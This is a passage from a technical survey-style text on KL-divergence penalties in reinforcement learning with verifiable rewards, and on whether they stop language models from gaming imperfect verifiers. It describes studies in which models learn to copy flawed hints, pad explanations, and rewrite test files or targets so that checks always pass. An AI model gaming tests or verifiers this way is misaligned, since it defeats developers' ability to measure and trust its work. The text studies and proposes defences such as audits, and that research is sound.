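*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a different repair, using k3 for the reported value and k2 for the gradient. This is exact when the samples come from the current policy, but the k2 gradient also becomes biased when they come from an older one.

These repairs give the correct penalty for each token separately, but they do not account for how an early token changes the divergence later in the response. For example, a model might commit to a hack in one token and diverge from the base policy mainly in the hundreds of tokens that follow. Shah and colleagues show that subtracting k1 from the reward, as in traditional RLHF, gives the right gradient for the whole response when the samples are fresh.

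They compared the options on mathematics problems at several values of β. Putting k1 in the loss sometimes made training unstable, and putting k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every value tested. The other two options were stable, but k1 in the reward gave better results than GRPO's k3 in the loss. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6.2% on mathematics tests and 19.1% on college science questions. With both stable options, lower β gave higher accuracy.

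According to *DeepSeek-R1*, one reason to keep the penalty out of the reward is that penalizing accumulated divergence may discourage long responses. The size of this effect depends on β. A long response that accumulates 10 nats loses 0.01 points of reward at β = 0.001 and 0.5 points at β = 0.05.

### Training without a penalized optimum

At β = 0, the exponential tilt is no longer the optimum that training aims for. With a pass-or-fail checker, every policy that always passes is optimal, whether it solves the problems or exploits the checker. Training therefore need not preserve the relative odds of accepted responses, and the 1/β bound on its KL divergence no longer applies. Which policy training reaches depends on the starting point, the algorithm and the number of steps.

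On the hard prompt described earlier, the base policy gives a correct answer once in 100,000 attempts and a hack that passes once in 1,000. As β approaches zero, the tilt approaches a policy that is correct about 1% of the time and hacks otherwise. Now suppose a simple model has one adjustable score each for correct answers, hacks and rejected responses, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Exact gradient ascent without a penalty changes each score at the rate

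π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

The hack's score initially rises 100 times as fast as the correct answer's, because the hack is 100 times as likely, and the gap then widens. By the time the model hacks 99% of the time, it answers correctly 0.003% of the time, about 300 times less often than under the tilt. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes how fast the model moves along this path but not the path itself. In a real network, responses share parameters, so the path will differ, but nothing in the objective pulls the model back towards the tilt.

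Recipes without a penalty usually still clip updates, which limits how much one batch can change a token's probability. *DAPO* stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 28% within a batch. If that rise repeated in every batch, a one-in-a-million token could become almost certain after 56 batches. DeepSeek used a looser limit in the first reinforcement learning stage for R1, allowing an elevenfold rise per batch, so the same change could take only six batches.

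Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies with or without a penalty. The limits on harm that depend only on the KL divergence between two policies also hold without one, but at β = 0 a developer has to measure that divergence. A run that saves memory by not loading a reference model does not measure it.

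## How far models drift when nothing penalizes drift

Even with β at zero, several things slow a model's drift. The model learns only from responses it has produced itself, clipping limits how far each update can go, and developers use small learning rates for a finite number of steps. But none of these restraints measures how far the model has moved from the base policy.

### Learning only from its own samples

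Supervised fine-tuning can pull a model towards text that someone else wrote. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a response only after the model has sampled it, and responses that the model seldom samples gain slowly. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, derive how much one update is expected to change a token's softmax score:

Δz(v) = η π(v) [ (1 − π(v)) A(v) − Σ π(u) A(u) ], summed over all other tokens u.

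Here η is the learning rate and A is a token's advantage, which is how much its reward exceeds the average. Because of the factor π(v), a token with a probability of 0.1% gains 500 times more slowly than an equally good token with a probability of 50%.

Suppose honest attempts at a problem pass 60% of the time, and a rare hack always passes. If we apply the formula repeatedly, the number of updates before the hack takes over is inversely proportional to its starting probability. A hack that starts out a thousand times rarer therefore needs a thousand times as many updates, but making it certain takes only 6.9 more nats of KL divergence. For very rare hacks, sampling can thus restrain the model more than a KL budget does. This restraint weakens with longer training, and a real network may learn the hack sooner because its responses share parameters.

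Sampling also restrains hacks that work on every problem less than it restrains solutions to a single problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes runs at β = 0 with 140 steps, 1,024 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, with the prompts drawn from about 7,500 problems. That makes about 1.1 million responses in total, but only about 150 per problem. A solution to one problem with a base probability of one in a million would almost certainly never appear. A hack with that probability on every problem would have a 68% chance of appearing at least once.

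### Clipping and small steps

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Path Not Taken* that clipping restrains a training run even without a KL penalty. If ε is the clipping range, the KL divergence between the policies before and after a small update is of order ε². Clipping does not limit the total drift over many updates, which depends on whether they point in the same direction. For small steps, KL grows with the square of the distance moved, so a thousand updates of 0.001 nats each lead to a divergence of about 1 nat if their directions are unrelated, and about 1,000 nats if their directions are all the same. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalized RLHF runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as it would if the steps all pointed in the same direction.

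The clipping range also affects where a model changes. *Sparse but Critical* compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one trained with clipping after a token's probability rose by 20% and the other after it rose by 28%. With the 20% limit, more next-token predictions stayed nearly the same, but the largest changes were larger than with the 28% limit.

Developers keep learning rates low mainly for stability. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) trained models at a rate of 0.000003 and found that rates above about 0.000005 destabilized training. A low rate makes each step smaller, but developers can take more steps.

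Some unpenalized runs break down anyway. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a set of long tasks for AI agents. Without a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001), the model's outputs lost most of their variety, and by step 90 the gradient was more than a thousand times as large as in any run with the penalty. The training reward was still 0.984, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen no problem. The comparison used one run per variant.

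Adding a KL penalty later in training may not help. *ARMOR* (2026) trained a model without a penalty until just before its validation score began to fall, then continued with a penalty that used this best checkpoint as the reference. The score still fell. The paper explains that a model can collapse onto a few "shortcut" responses with little increase in KL divergence if the reference already produces them.

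### Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning

The best evidence that reinforcement learning stays relatively close to its starting point without a penalty comes from research on forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either GRPO with no KL penalty or supervised fine-tuning. They tried dozens of settings and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. As GRPO raised accuracy on the new task, scores on those benchmarks barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning also improved the new task but lowered the benchmark scores, most sharply in mathematics.

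The KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, regardless of the training method. A quadratic curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. The classifier could label an odd digit with any odd digit and an even digit with any even one, so it could reach perfect accuracy in many ways. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose training labels that gave perfect accuracy at the lowest possible KL, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

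They also tested which part of reinforcement learning kept the model close to its starting point. A version that learned only from its successes behaved like GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from bad examples drifted like supervised fine-tuning. The deciding factor was whether the model trained on its own current outputs.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. GRPO gave similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following.

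They also fine-tuned each model on correct answers that it had produced before training. These answers are samples from the policy closest in KL to the original model among those that always pass, yet for a similar gain this method caused more forgetting than GRPO. Training toward a policy close to the original therefore does not guarantee that the model stays close to it, perhaps because the network overfits a fixed set of samples. Generating new samples at the start of each epoch substantially reduced the forgetting.

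Forgetting is also a poor guide to hacking, because a model could retain its old skills and still have learned to hack on the new task. The divergence that best predicted forgetting was KL with the two policies swapped from their order in the KL penalty. It mostly measures what the model has stopped doing and barely rises when a rare hack becomes common.

### Movement the reward did not require

For a pass-or-fail reward, Shenfeld and colleagues split the KL divergence of a policy that always passes into two parts:

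KL(π ‖ π₀) = −ln a + KL(π ‖ π₀ given a pass),

where a is the base policy's pass rate. The first part is the minimum that the reward requires, and the second is the excess. They prove that under certain conditions, policy-gradient training ends with the smallest KL of any policy that always passes and that the model can represent. If the model can represent every policy, the excess is then zero.

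The proof treats training as a repeated cycle of conditioning the current policy on passing and then fitting the model to the result. It allows imperfect fits only if their errors add up to a finite total. Ordinary training instead takes a small step towards each fit. In the simple model with one score each for correct answers, hacks and rejected responses, the errors shrink too slowly for their total to be finite, and training does not preserve the odds between correct answers and hacks. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that neural networks generally lack the mathematical structure the proof assumes.

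A policy can have a small excess and still hack every time. On the hard prompt where the base policy hacks once in 1,000 attempts and answers correctly once in 100,000, always passing requires at least 6.90 nats. A policy that always hacks exceeds this minimum by only 0.01 nats, while one that always answers correctly exceeds it by 4.6 nats because it excludes hacks that the verifier would accept.

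Ordinary learning can also make a model drift further than its improvement requires. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a solution has 20 steps and training raises the success rate of each step from 70% to 95%, the chance of getting all 20 right rises from 0.08% to 36%. That increase requires a KL divergence of at least 1.9 nats, but improving every step independently produces 4.0 nats, because the model also gets better at individual steps in attempts that still fail at other steps.

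Token counts in *Sparse but Critical* suggest that the excess KL is much larger in practice. In its experiment, a 32-billion-parameter base model wrote solutions to competition problems, with some of its tokens replaced by choices from a version trained with DAPO's method, which has no KL penalty. Replacing about 280 tokens per response, or 7.8%, raised accuracy from 8% to over 44%, roughly the trained model's level. By the data-processing inequality, that improvement requires a KL divergence of at least 0.48 nats. The paper calls a position highly divergent when its Jensen–Shannon divergence exceeds 0.1, which implies a KL divergence of at least 0.04 nats. If all 280 positions meet that threshold, the total is at least 12 nats, about 24 times the minimum. This is an estimate from the number of replaced tokens, not a measurement of the run's KL.

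### How many weights change

Reinforcement learning appears to leave most of a model's weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, including 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. For reinforcement learning, the unchanged share was almost the same with a KL penalty (69.8%) as without one (68.8%).

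Much of this apparent lack of change comes from rounding. Models commonly store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that loses changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% had the same bfloat16 value afterwards. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small updates accumulate, so many of them eventually change the bfloat16 values. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in 32-bit precision, the models performed just as well and nearly all the sparsity in the weight updates disappeared.

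Zhu and colleagues also found a flaw in the original count, which treated weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. A tiny weight could double and still count as unchanged. With a corrected test, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged, including 38% in a ProRL model trained for more than 3,000 steps. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) likewise reports that more weights change as training continues.

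Zhu and colleagues argue that there is a real pattern behind the rounding, because separate runs from the same pretrained model tend to change the same regions of its weights. But changing only a small share of the weights does not limit how much behaviour can change, and 14% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 671 billion parameters is still about 94 billion. In the image-classifier experiment, the size of the weight changes also predicted forgetting much less well than KL did.

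### Reweighting or new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models to do anything the base model could not already do. Much of the dispute concerns pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Yue and colleagues found that RLVR often raises pass@1 without raising pass@k for large k, and sometimes lowers the latter. For example, a base model with a 2% chance of solving each problem on each attempt has a pass@256 of 99%. If training makes it solve 60% of the problems every time and the rest never, its pass@1 rises from 2% to 60% but its pass@256 falls to 60%.

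*The Invisible Leash*, another 2025 paper, makes a related theoretical argument. According to the 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the paper shows that standard training cannot produce outputs that initially had zero probability, and that finite sampling can shrink the range of outputs that training encounters. The first limit excludes nothing for a softmax model, because softmax gives every output a nonzero probability. The second depends on how many samples the developer can draw.

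According to the survey, however, ProRL kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, though it plateaued on others. ProRL used a KL penalty with reference resets, so its results show what long training can do when the reference moves too. Even a clear gain is hard to interpret, because a model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of about 1%.

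Studies of models' internal workings have not settled the matter. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the distribution of outputs but does not reshape how the model represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. The papers examine different things, so both could be right.

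Yao and colleagues propose that both sides describe stages of the same process. At first, training reinforces good choices that the model already makes often, and the probability of a rarer but better choice hardly changes. Once the common choice is nearly certain, its probability stops growing. Occasional samples of the better choice can then raise that choice's probability and lower the common one's. On this account, short runs narrow a model's abilities and long ones can extend them. Their analysis considers one token at a time and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

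But "better" in this account means only that the verifier accepts it more often. A rare hack that always passes is better in this sense, and long training eventually finds it. A run that looks safe after a few hundred steps may therefore not have run long enough for such a hack to spread.

If RLVR only reweights the base model's outputs, that rules out only hacks that the base model would never sample. Training could still produce whole responses that the base model would almost never write, because familiar tokens can combine into unfamiliar text. In *Sparse but Critical*, more than 80% of the DAPO-trained model's top choices at highly divergent positions were among the base model's top three. But if a response depends on 280 such choices, and the base model makes each with a probability of one in three, it would make all of them about once in 10^134 attempts. Training can assemble a long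 hack from steps that are each plausible under the base model.

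## Whether staying close stops models from gaming verifiers

Three studies from 2026 trained models against verifiers whose errors the researchers knew exactly. Their main runs used no KL penalty, so only sampling, small steps and the network itself kept the models near their base policies. In all three, some models learned to game the verifier. One study also varied the KL coefficient β.

### Correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers

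Moya and colleagues sort responses into correct answers, accepted errors (which they call hacks) and rejected answers. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Let p be the pass rate and q the share of passing responses that are hacks. Accuracy is then p(1 − q), and during training it changes at the rate

(1 − q) × (rate of change of p) − p × (rate of change of q).

The first term is the accuracy gained as more responses pass, and the second is the accuracy lost as hacks make up a larger share of those that pass. Exact gradient ascent on the verifier's reward never lowers p, but accuracy still falls whenever the second term is larger. For example, a model with a pass rate of 60% and a hack share of 30% is right 42% of the time. If the pass rate rises to 61%, accuracy falls when the hack share rises above about 31.1%.

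Two things determine whether that share grows. For each group of responses, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability with respect to the model's weights. With subscripts C for correct answers, H for hacks and R for rejected answers, the hack share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q |s_H − s_C|² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias. It is never negative, and it grows with the hack share because common hacks contribute more to the reward gradient than rare ones. The first term is leakage, which is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. This could happen when a model is learning to get the last line of an answer right, if copying that line from somewhere is easier to learn than working it out.

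In the simplest model, with one adjustable score for each group, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q. The share of hacks then grows only if they already make up more than half of the passing responses. A network with shared weights can have a very different threshold.

Moya and colleagues tested this in a small artificial problem with eight prompts, 48 possible responses to each, exact gradients and no KL penalty. Leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4q, so the initial threshold was a hack share of 25%. The pass rate always started at two-thirds.

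- With a starting hack share of 10%, accuracy and the pass rate both rose.
- With 30%, accuracy rose at first and then fell.
- With 50%, accuracy fell from the beginning.

They then kept the share at 30% and changed only how the policy represented the rejected responses. Accuracy kept rising when this made leakage more negative, but fell after a brief rise when it made leakage positive. Each response's probability under the base policy was the same in every case. The exponential tilt depends only on those probabilities and the rewards, so it would have been the same too. A developer who knew the base policy's exact hack rate could not have predicted from it whether accuracy would keep rising or fall.

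### Why the verifier's feedback is not enough

Can a developer suppress hacks with a better training method, using only the verifier's feedback? Moya and colleagues prove that no such method can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking correct answers:

1. Take any labelling of the passing responses as correct answers and hacks, and swap the two labels.
2. The verifier gives the same rewards under both labellings. Training therefore produces the same record, and any method that relies on that record makes the same updates.
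3. An update that makes hacks rarer without making correct answers rarer does the opposite once the labels are swapped. The method therefore fails under at least one of the labellings.

The proof covers a KL penalty because the penalty depends only on the probabilities that the two policies assign to responses. It covers gradient regularization for a similar reason.

This is a worst-case result, so a penalty may still work on a particular task. A developer can check the base policy's passing responses and, if few are hacks, rule out a labelling in which most of them are. The penalty itself does not provide this information.

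The proposed remedy is to audit some of the passing responses for correctness and add a correction during training that makes the hacks found less likely. Before applying the correction, the method removes the part that points along the reward gradient, so that suppressing hacks does not slow the rise in the pass rate.

### Copying the hint

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a lookup table. The verifier checks only the last two digits of the 12-digit answer. Every prompt contains a hint that ends correctly but has an error earlier, so copying the hint passes. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran GRPO at β = 0 for 20 rounds, which used only 320 responses. The results in the table are averages over five runs on test prompts.

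| | Correct | Hacks | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0.6% |
| GRPO, all passing responses audited | 97.2% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| GRPO, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% | 0.5% |

The partial audit needed about 72 labels per run. A simpler correction without the projection reached similar final accuracy, but more slowly.

The researchers designed this task to produce hacking. Every prompt contained a hint, and the fine-tuning data demonstrated how to use it, so hacks were already more common than correct answers before reinforcement learning began. But the experiment does show that a model can fail completely without moving far from where it started. By the data-processing inequality, the change from the first row to the second, the hacking model, requires a KL divergence of at least 0.80 nats, and the change from the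 first row to the third, the accurate model, requires at least 1.04. If both models had stayed at these minimums, a KL limit of 0.9 nats would have allowed the hacking model and excluded the accurate one.

A penalty might have helped in a different way, because the exponential tilt preserves the odds between hacks and correct answers. If all the prompts were alike, accuracy at the optimum would therefore have risen to about 44% as β approached zero. That is poor, but it is 20 times what GRPO reached without a penalty. The difference depends on whether training actually preserves those odds.

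### How training on one problem changes the answers to another

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a problem small enough to calculate every probability. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answered 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, by choosing one of 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the number of verifier errors the same.

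The base model was right 44.1% of the time. On average across problems, 12.8% of the probability it gave to accepted answers was on the wrong one. This hack share would stay at 12.8% for every β at the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, but the main runs had no penalty. When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5% and accuracy rose to 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the average share rose to 16.0% and accuracy reached only 84.0%.

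The explanation is that all the problems train the same weights. Suppose that a fraction u of problems accept a certain wrong answer, that the model gives it the same probability on each problem, and that the model's pass rate is V. Where the verifier accepts the answer, its reward is 1 − V above average, and training makes it more likely. Where the verifier rejects the answer, its reward is V below average, and training makes it less likely. If each problem's update affects the others equally, the net push is proportional to

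u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

A wrong answer that passes on 60% of problems therefore becomes more likely while the pass rate is 50%, and less likely once the pass rate reaches 70%. If an error passes on only one problem, training on all the others pushes its probability down.

In a real network, the updates don't affect each other equally, and the model may produce the wrong answer mostly on problems where it is accepted. The formula can weight each problem to allow for these differences, but it still describes only part of the interaction. The weighted formula correctly predicted the direction of the other problems' combined effect for 70% of the individual problems the researchers checked.

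To test whether sharing was responsible, Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own copy of the transformer. All the copies started from the same base model and took the same number of steps. With separate copies, the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer made almost no difference. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, the copies reached 95.9% accuracy, and their hack share fell by 9 percentage points.

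The Bayesian account fails here as a description of ordinary training. It describes an optimum in which the probability of each response can change independently, but training a shared network cannot change one response without affecting others. Even the separate copies did not keep the base model's hack share, because gradient ascent on a single problem does not preserve the odds either.

The direction of the change also depended on the learning rate. At the rate the researchers chose for the main results, ten runs with a universal wrong answer ended with hack shares from 2% to 56%, and the median was below the starting level. At three times that rate, the share rose by an average of 60 percentage points, to about 73%, although errors that worked on only one problem still became rarer. Similarly, with sampled GRPO, the share of single-problem errors fell by 10 points and that of universal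 ones rose by 66.

### Adding the penalty back

Li, Pandey and Chen then varied only β. For wrong answers that worked on a single problem, a penalty with β = 0.3 returned the hack share to the base model's level, as the Bayesian account predicts. Training without the penalty had nearly eliminated these errors, so the penalty made hacks more common. It also lowered accuracy, from 97.8% at β = 0 to 82.1% at β = 0.3.

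More training at β = 0.3 would not have helped much. For the distribution the base model was trained to match, the exact optimum at this β has an accuracy of about 82%, so the run had essentially reached it. A smaller β would raise the optimum's accuracy, but never above 87.2%, because on average 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers would still go to wrong ones.

The same limit seems much more useful against an error that works everywhere. At the higher learning rate, unpenalized training raised that error's share of the probability on accepted answers to about 73%, while a penalized optimum would have kept it at about 13%. The β comparison covered only the lower learning rate, where the average harm was small. A KL penalty thus keeps the model at the base policy's mixture of hacks and correct answers, which helps only when training would otherwise make that mixture worse.

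Fixing the verifier can do more, if the developer chooses the right errors to fix. In another experiment, the verifier accepted two wrong answers for each problem, one shared by all problems and one specific to that problem. Removing either kind eliminated 64 errors. After training, accuracy was 98.7% with the shared answer removed and 90.9% with the specific ones removed. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so developers could not have detected the lower accuracy from the reward.

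The study is tiny by the standards of language models. Its responses are two digits long, and the researchers planted the wrong answers during earlier training. In a large model, a hack shared across problems would be a general method, such as editing a test file. Nobody has yet measured how training on one problem spreads such a method to others, as this study did for digits.

### Which verifier errors do the most damage

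In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026), a model explains why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the type of data. The system's rules are a short program, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered to each decision. The true reward is high when an explanation cites all the features in some minimal reason for the decision and no irrelevant ones.

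A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained for 150 steps against either the exact reward or one of several degraded verifiers. The listed training settings include no KL term. The model's true reward was 0.731 at the start and averaged 0.871 after training on the exact reward. The table shows how far below 0.871 the true reward was after training on each degraded verifier. Where the table gives two figures, each is from a different random seed.

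| Verifier | True reward after training | Loss against exact reward |
|---|---|---|
| Checks whether the cited features suffice for the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 0.204, 0.232 |
| Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.692 | 0.179 |
| Checks only "allow" or "block" | 0.714 | 0.158 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.641 | 0.230 |
| Misreads 15% at random | 0.678, 0.648 | 0.193, 0.223 |
| Misreads 5% at random | 0.821 | 0.051 |
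| Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 | 0.027, 0.065 |
| Has one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | −0.003, 0.031 |
| Uses a language model to find the citations | 0.865 | 0.006 |

Models trained on the first two verifiers learned to pad their explanations with extra features, which never lowers either score. By the end of one run, the model was citing 8.6 of the ten features on average. It scored 0.988 on that run's verifier in training, but the true reward fell below its starting value, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

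The verifier that checked only the decision passed nearly every response from the start, so 137 of the 150 steps had no differences in reward to learn from and made no update. The final true reward was within the margin of error of the starting value. This model stayed close to its base policy and did not hack, but it missed almost all the improvement that the exact reward produced.

A KL limit is poorly suited to stopping the padding hack. The starting model already cited five or six features in a typical explanation, so padding only required it to cite more.

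The amount of harm padding does is less certain. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings, the loss from the first verifier was positive in all ten comparisons but ranged only from 0.017 to 0.096. They tested several explanations for the smaller effect, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for it.

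Before training, they also measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. This error rate helped predict which verifiers would cause trouble. Among verifiers with the same error rate, those that scored explanations too generously did more damage than those that scored them too harshly.

### A trace of cheating in the base model

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the base policy's habits matter. In its task, a model is given some numbers and must use them to write an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test, so it can pass by solving the problem, by changing the target to something easier, or by rewriting the test so that it always succeeds.

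Only two of eight instruction-tuned models learned to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning with GRPO. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, a common filter for such data, but o4-mini had occasionally cheated when stuck, and about 1.2% of the solutions they kept were hacks.

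After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Several began to exploit the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Other models were more resistant, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all. As cheating spread, legitimate performance levelled off or declined.

In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2,000 examples and varied only the proportion that contained cheating. Hacking started later when that proportion was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. In two of the three small models, hacking also levelled off lower at 5%, at rates of about 19% and 40%, compared with 45% to 52% at the higher proportions. The third model reached about 80% whatever the proportion.

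These comparisons vary the starting model and its fine-tuning data, not the KL penalty, but we can still estimate the divergence involved. If a fine-tuned model starts out cheating at the 1.2% rate of its training data, raising that rate to 96% requires a KL divergence of at least 4.1 nats, compared with 13.1 from a starting rate of one in a million. At β = 0.04, the penalty for 4.1 nats would be only 0.16 points of reward.

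Fine-tuning also makes the hack much easier to find. Reinforcement learning went through 4,000 problems five times, with eight responses to each problem on each pass, for a total of 160,000 responses. A policy that cheated 1.2% of the time would produce about 1,900 hacks even if the rate never rose, while one that cheated once in a million responses would have about a 15% chance of producing even one.

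How well a KL penalty discourages a hack depends on the reference model. Developers usually measure KL from the fine-tuned model that enters reinforcement learning. If that model has already learned a hack, the penalty discourages it from unlearning the hack. Measuring from the model before fine-tuning would penalize the hack more, but it would also penalize everything useful the model learned from fine-tuning.

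Test tampering also occurs outside laboratory puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues cite reports of the same kind of cheating in production training environments, including one by MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2025. Li, Pandey and Chen write that MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that reward hacking learned in production training generalized into broader misalignment.

Li, Pandey and Chen also suggest that studies of imperfect verifiers disagree because some flaws can be exploited on every problem and others on only one. Editing the test file works on every Countdown-Code problem, so training on every problem reinforces it. In Chuyifei Zhang's study of leaky code tests, each flaw was specific to one task, and reinforcement learning did not make each task's rewarded errors more common. The explanation fits Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication results, but they have not tested it on language models.

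### Delay, prevention and lost learning

A KL penalty might reduce hacking without hurting performance on the task, reduce it by slowing all learning, or only delay it. Telling these apart requires runs that differ only in β, with true performance measured throughout.

The most favourable comparison comes from Ackermann and colleagues' experiment in which a language model judged school mathematics. The larger model finished far more accurate with a penalty than without one, so the penalty did more than reduce hacking at the expense of learning. But final accuracy cannot show whether the penalty prevented the collapse or only delayed it.

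In *(N,K)-Puzzle*, the weak penalty failed to stop the decline and the strong penalty blocked learning, so these results are closer to the other two outcomes. In the multiplication experiment, the penalty increased hacking and reduced accuracy for single-problem errors, which is worse than any of the three outcomes.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) also reports a trade-off. A stronger KL penalty kept the model's outputs more like human ones but limited the gain in reward, and removing the penalty did the reverse. But similarity to human text doesn't measure hacking, especially when some of the human examples cheat.

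On Countdown-Code, the same paper found that models trained with ordinary RLVR quickly learned to exploit the test. The paper's method, VARL, adds a second reward learned from demonstrations during training. Although one in ten demonstrations showed cheating, VARL produced very little hacking and came close to the accuracy of a model trained on the true reward. Like the audits, the demonstrations provided some information about correct behaviour that the test did not.
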